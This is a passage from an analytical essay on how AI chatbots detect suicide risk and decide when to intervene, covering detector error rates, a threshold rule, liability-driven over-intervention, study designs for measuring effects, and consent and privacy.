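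A person the user chose is a much better first recipient of an alert than the police, because a friend can check on the user unarmed and without a warrant. Users should be able to name a second contact in case the first is asleep or on holiday. Teenagers have the most to gain from choosing who is alerted. A boy whose distress is about his father may unlink the account or say nothing if his father is the only person who can receive the alert. Letting him add an aunt or a school counsellor, with a parent's knowledge, would keep an adult involved whom he might talk to.

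OpenAI could test whether these alerts work without withholding one from anyone who has asked for it. It could randomly choose which users see a prompt to name a contact, then compare the two groups over the following year, including everyone who ignored the prompt. The French researchers similarly randomised the offer of help with a directive.

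## How sure a system should be before it intervenes

Every alert, referral or refusal made for a user's safety depends on a prediction that the user is in danger. Even with a good detector, most of these predictions will be wrong, because so few users are in danger at any one time.

### Most flagged users are not at risk

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and the same share, 1,500 people, are at risk. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would find 1,350 people at risk and miss 150. It would also flag 9,985 of the 998,500 users who are not at risk, so only about 12% of the 11,335 people flagged would be at risk.

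The 90% and the 1% are assumptions, but researchers have published figures for real detectors. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot whose conversations are audited by a separate AI model. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the model's flags and found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six and five others, so 55% of its flags were correct.

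Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by Verily, a health technology company, against general-purpose filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA. They used 1,800 simulated messages of their own and 794 from a dataset published by NVIDIA. The last column of the table applies each result to a population in which 0.15% are at risk.

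| Detector | Tested on | At-risk cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | – | 90% | 1% | 12% |
| Ash's auditing model | Real conversations | 100% | 0.8% | 15% |
| Verily | Verily's messages | 99% | 0.8% | 16% |
| Verily | NVIDIA's messages | 98% | 14% | 1% |
| OpenAI | Verily's messages | 42% | 0.1% | 39% |
| OpenAI | NVIDIA's messages | 88% | 10% | 1% |
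| NVIDIA | Verily's messages | 76% | 24% | 0.5% |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA's messages | 91% | 11% | 1% |

The assumed detector looks realistic, perhaps generous. Verily's filter did much worse on messages from outside the company. Verily's own test set may have been too easy, because its harmless messages were about things like appointments and insurance, which are hard to mistake for a crisis. OpenAI's filter missed more than half the crises in that set, partly because it isn't designed to detect some kinds, such as neglect. The Ash result comes from real users but rests on six cases, so the true catch rate could be as low as 54%. Employees of the companies did much of this research.

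Reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct flags more than catching missed cases would. Halving the assumed detector's false alarms would raise that share from 12% to 21%, while catching everyone at risk would raise it only to 13%.

The companies with the most users have published less about this. Anthropic uses a small AI model to decide when to show Claude's users a banner with crisis resources, and the model flags fiction about suicide as well as real distress. In late 2025 the company reported how often Claude responded appropriately in tests, but gave no error rates for the banner. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that works with AI companies on shared guidance, says the ways chatbots detect risk are often opaque.

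A detector's estimate should also change as a conversation goes on. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested AI models on Chinese group chats and found that the models could recognise harmless conversations after reading 30% of the text, but recognised suicide attempts, the most serious category, much better once they had read most of it. Reassuring early messages are therefore weak evidence that someone is safe.

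### A rule for when to intervene

Whether 12% is high enough depends on what the system does next. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is at risk. Let *B* be the benefit of the intervention to someone who is at risk, and *H* the harm to someone who isn't. Let *D* be the cost of lost disclosure, meaning the harm done when people stop confiding because they know the system intervenes, shared out over each intervention. Intervening does more good than harm when

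*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H* + *D*

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives

*p* > (*H* + *D*) / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose a strong intervention, such as messaging a relative, helps a person at risk four times as much as it harms a person who is not (*B* = 4*H*). If we ignore lost disclosure for now, the system should be more than 1/5 (20%) sure that the person is at risk before it intervenes. If the benefit of a mild intervention, such as asking directly about suicidal thoughts, is 20 times the harm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

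At 12%, only the mild intervention passes. Out of 100 flagged users, 12 are at risk and 88 are not. The strong intervention does 12 × 4 = 48 units of good and 88 units of harm, while the mild one does 240 units of good for the same 88 units of harm. (A unit is the harm to one person who isn't at risk, which is much smaller for a question than for a message to a relative.)

Lost disclosure can reverse the second result. If *D* is more than about one and a half times *H*, even the mild intervention fails at 12%. A question would probably reduce disclosure only a little, but a call to the police could reduce it a lot. The people most likely to stop disclosing may also be the ones at risk, who were the least keen on escalation in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues. The preference for being shown resources or handed to a human over continuing the conversation scored +1.30 among people with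 no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had had them, and +0.07, almost no preference, among those with two or more markers of risk. Opinion on being connected to a human immediately was split, with 22% ranking it first and 25% last.

Nobody has measured *B*, *H* or *D* for a chatbot, so the 20% and 5% are only illustrations. The rule is still useful for identifying the source of a disagreement. Two people who accept the same detector figures can disagree about an alert because they differ on how many lives it saves or how many people it silences, which are separate questions with different evidence.

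In practice, staff time often sets the threshold. Stamatis and colleagues ran their auditing model four times on each conversation. At first they sent clinicians every conversation that the model had flagged at least once and the app's live safety filter had missed. Of 276 such conversations, 231 showed no sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The clinicians could not keep up, so the researchers began to require three flags out of four. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* similarly found that the extra work for clinicians depends on the threshold a hospital picks. Workload is a real constraint, but it doesn't measure how much a false alarm hurts the user.

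### Asking before doing more

The rule also suggests using a mild intervention to find out whether a stronger one is justified. Suppose the system asks all 11,335 flagged users whether they are thinking about suicide, and 60% of those at risk say yes, along with 4% of the others. Then 810 people at risk and about 400 others say yes, so 67% of those who say yes are at risk, well above the 20% needed for the strong intervention. But 540 people at risk say no, and more would if they knew that saying yes would lead to a message to their mother.

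In Koko's trial of crisis referrals, 66% of the 1,580 users its software flagged agreed that they were in crisis, 18% said the software was wrong, and 17% said they had been writing about someone else. Some of the denials were probably untrue, since 41% of the users who said the software was wrong and answered the follow-up reported using a crisis service within hours. A denial should therefore lower the system's estimate of the chance that a user is in crisis, but not to zero.

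Human review can also raise *p*. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read a flagged conversation before the company messages a trusted contact, which makes sense for an intervention that needs a higher *p*. Reviewers can improve on the software only if they notice things it doesn't detect, and OpenAI hasn't said how often they overrule it.

### Being at risk is not the same as benefiting

The 12% is an average, and risk may vary widely among the flagged users. Suppose we sort all 11,335 of them by detector score. Of the 1,000 with the highest scores, 600 (60%) are at risk, compared with 650 (12%) of the next 5,335 and 100 (2%) of the lowest 5,000. The strong intervention is justified for the first group, although it failed the rule for flagged users as a whole. The mild one is justified for the first two groups but not the third, although it passed overall. A company should therefore apply the rule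 to the users who barely qualify, since a change in the threshold would affect them.

The benefit also varies from person to person. *Precision Medicine for Suicide Prevention* (2025) notes that the treatments recommended for people at high risk often cut later suicide attempts by about half, but that some patients benefit a lot, some a little, and some not at all. Suppose an alert to a relative helps 40 of every 100 people at risk by 10 units each and harms the other 60 by 3 units each, perhaps because the relative is part of the problem. The average benefit is 2.2 units, so *B* is positive, yet most correctly flagged people end up worse off. Asking people whom they could bear to tell might identify many of those whom the alert would harm. Among the American veterans, hospitalisation also made almost no difference on average but may have helped some and harmed others.

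Even a mild offer of help to people who really are at risk can do harm. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan for a trial in outpatients whose answers to a routine depression questionnaire suggested suicidal thoughts. The results, published in 2022, covered more than 18,000 people. Over 18 months, about 3.1% of those who received usual care harmed themselves or died by suicide, compared with 3.3% of those offered a care manager and 3.9% of those offered online training in coping skills. The difference between the online training and usual care was statistically significant.

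It is not clear why the training did worse, and many patients never used it. But it was voluntary, taught techniques from an effective therapy, and reached people through online messages, much as a chatbot would. The trial therefore gives anyone setting a threshold reason to doubt that a friendly offer is harmless. It is better evidence about mild interventions than most of the evidence on chatbots, because the researchers assigned patients at random and took the outcomes from records.

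"At risk" can also be defined broadly or narrowly. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review, cites figures of 13.2 million American adults with serious thoughts of suicide in a year and 14.2 suicides per 100,000 people, which is well over 200 people with such thoughts for every death. If a company counts everyone with suicidal thoughts as at risk, *p* will be fairly high, but *B* must be correspondingly lower because most of those people would have survived without the intervention. Taking *p* from the broad definition and *B* from the narrow one would be a mistake, because it would treat every flagged person who mentions suicide as someone who would otherwise die.

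### How fear of liability lowers the threshold

A company is more likely to be sued over a death than over a needless alert, so it may not use the rule that is best for its users. Suppose it gives full weight to the benefit of the strong intervention but only a quarter weight to the harm. Its threshold then falls from 20% to about 6%, and it will send alerts at a probability of 12%, when they do more harm than good.

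Doctors seem to intervene more when they face greater malpractice liability. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan used the records of elderly heart patients to compare American states that had limited this liability with states that had not. They reported in 1996 that the limits cut hospital spending by 5% to 9% with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently provided some of the treatment more to protect themselves than to help patients.

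Psychiatrists also report acting defensively. Keith Passmore and Wai-Ching Leung surveyed psychiatrists in northern England for a 2002 paper, and 75% of the 96 who responded said they had done so in the past month. About a fifth had admitted a patient to hospital out of excessive caution, and more had ordered closer observation for the same reason. The doctors were describing their own motives, and those with something to say about lawsuits may have been more likely to reply. But saying that you put someone in hospital to protect yourself is unflattering, so I expect the true figure to be higher.

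Developers can build this caution into a detector. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes an AI agent instructed, "When in doubt, classify as suicide". This is reasonable if the agent casts one vote among several, or if it only filters cases for a human reader. Using the same instruction to trigger alerts would amount to assuming that false alarms do no harm.

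A company that cared only about keeping users talking might intervene too little, and the threat of a lawsuit could push it closer to the right threshold. But that threat also gives companies a reason to do whatever looks best in court, such as recording a hundred referrals, whether or not anyone used them. A company that could show which interventions helped would have a better defence and a reason to drop those that didn't.

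### Comparing users near the threshold

Companies could measure the effects of their interventions with data they already collect. Suppose a system shows a crisis banner to every user whose risk score reaches 0.80. Someone who scores 0.81 is probably much like someone who scores 0.79, but only the first sees the banner. If 12% of users just above 0.80 later report contacting a crisis service and 9% of those just below do, the banner probably explains the difference. Researchers call this comparison a *regression discontinuity* design.

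This comparison works only if nothing else changes at the same score. If a different model also takes over at 0.80, the company can't separate the banner's effect from the model's. Users may also cross the line repeatedly, scoring 0.79 one night and 0.85 the next, so the company should sort them by the first score that brings them near it. Where human reviewers approve only some alerts, the company should compare outcomes for everyone above the line with outcomes for everyone below it, then divide the difference by the difference in the share of each group that got an alert. The estimate of hospitalisation's effect in Allegheny County used the same calculation.

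The result applies only to users near the threshold. This makes it less useful for judging the banner as a whole, but those are the users a company needs to know about when deciding whether to move the threshold.

Stamatis and colleagues checked 318 conversations that fell just below the stricter threshold and found none in which a person at risk had gone without crisis resources. This shows that the stricter threshold missed little, but it doesn't show whether the resources helped anyone.

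The American veterans' health system uses a statistical model to identify the patients at highest risk and has clinicians contact them. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* compared changes in these patients with changes in other groups, before and after the programme began, and reported a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented suicide attempt over six months. As with community treatment orders, the comparison matters because people flagged at their worst tend to improve anyway.

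### Randomising the form of help

A randomised trial would be even more convincing, and it needn't deny anyone help. The company could respond to every flagged user but randomise the type of response. For example, half might get a phone number and half a question about what makes calling difficult. Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody has tested which kind of reply best leads people to seek help after they turn down a referral.

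No major chatbot company appears to have published such a trial, or a comparison of users just above and just below its own threshold. Koko's trial is probably the closest. Assigning users to groups was technically easy, because Jaroszewski and colleagues could use the tool that Koko normally used to test features such as the app's colours.

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested two kinds of alert in American neurology clinics. When a model put a patient's risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days at 2% or more, the system randomly showed the doctor either a pop-up that interrupted their work or a small icon. Doctors decided to assess the patient's risk at 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the icon.

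Whether it helped the patients is much less clear. The records showed no suicide attempts within 30 days in either group, but the model had given these 561 patients an average risk of about 3.4%, which implies roughly 19 attempts. Either the records missed some attempts or the model's risk estimates were far too high. A company that uses a detector's score as *p* in the rule could make the same mistake, so it should first check how often users with a score of, say, 12% turn out to be at risk.

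Serious outcomes are so rare that most trials are too small to detect a change in them. If 10 in every 10,000 flagged users would otherwise die within a year, a trial would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8. No hospital could run a trial that large, but OpenAI might have enough ChatGPT users to do it, provided it could find out who had died.

Neither design measures *D*. Users above and below the line, like both groups in a trial, have read the same news stories about chatbots that call the police. If the policy frightens them all into silence, the groups will still look alike. To detect this, a company would have to vary the policy between whole communities. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a plan to introduce a suicide risk model in three American health systems in stages, in a random order,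 so that places still waiting serve as the comparison. A company could introduce a new kind of alert region by region in the same way, and use anonymous surveys to ask whether people with suicidal thoughts had told the chatbot about them.

### What a company can observe

A company can easily see whether a user clicked a helpline link, kept talking or came back the next day, but all three are poor measures of whether the person is better off. Someone who never returns may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

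Clicks can be misleading. *Using Google Search Ads to Promote Lethal Means Safety in Military Veterans* found, as earlier studies had, that people searching for terms about suicidal thoughts were less likely to click on an advert offering help than people making other searches. New wording might therefore attract more clicks by appealing to the people who need help least.

Morrin recommends asking users soon after a conversation about things such as how agitated they feel, how strongly they want to continue, and how they slept that night. He also wants researchers to link donated transcripts to health records, with consent, so that they can see hospital admissions and self-harm. Surveys may miss the people most at risk. In Koko's trial, 51% of those who ignored the follow-up had been classed as high risk, compared with 46% of those who answered, though the difference could be due to chance.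 Health records don't depend on people answering a survey, but they miss anyone who never sought care.

### Consent and privacy

Experimenting on people in crisis understandably makes others uneasy. Koko ran another experiment on at-risk users as "nonhuman subjects research", so the users lacked some of the usual protections for safety and privacy. According to a downes.ca account of Motherboard's reporting, experts called it everything from "distasteful" to "inexcusable". Koko's founder, Rob Morris, replied that social media companies were doing too little for these users, and that asking for consent might have discouraged people from taking part.

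Morris has a point about consent, but it doesn't justify skipping outside review. In the neurology trial, an ethics board agreed to waive consent because asking for it could have prompted the risk assessments the researchers wanted to count. The team also included ethicists and consulted the hospital's lawyers. Simon and colleagues randomised patients first and then sought consent only from those offered a new programme, while the rest continued their usual care. Both arrangements could work for chatbots when, as far as anyone knows, every version of the reply is at least as good as current practice.

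Companies already change how their chatbots respond to suicidal users whenever they release a new model, and they don't ask those users for permission. A trial exposes people to the same uncertainty, but its results can show which response works better. This argument supports testing two wordings of a referral without consent, but not testing alerts to relatives or the police, which can do irreversible harm. A company should test those alerts only on adults who have agreed to them in advance.

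Privacy is harder to protect, because measuring an effect over a year requires keeping a list of people whom software suspects of being suicidal. An insurer or an abusive partner could use that list to do them serious harm. Morrin suggests collecting as little data as possible, storing names separately from conversations, and letting researchers work on the data only in a secure environment. The company could also delete scores far from the threshold, since the comparison needs only those near it.

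A company that studies its interventions should ask users for permission to link their health records, but this will skew the results. People who trust the company are more likely to agree, and they are the least likely to be frightened into silence by an alert. The study would probably make interventions look safer than they are, so the company should also anonymously survey those who refuse.
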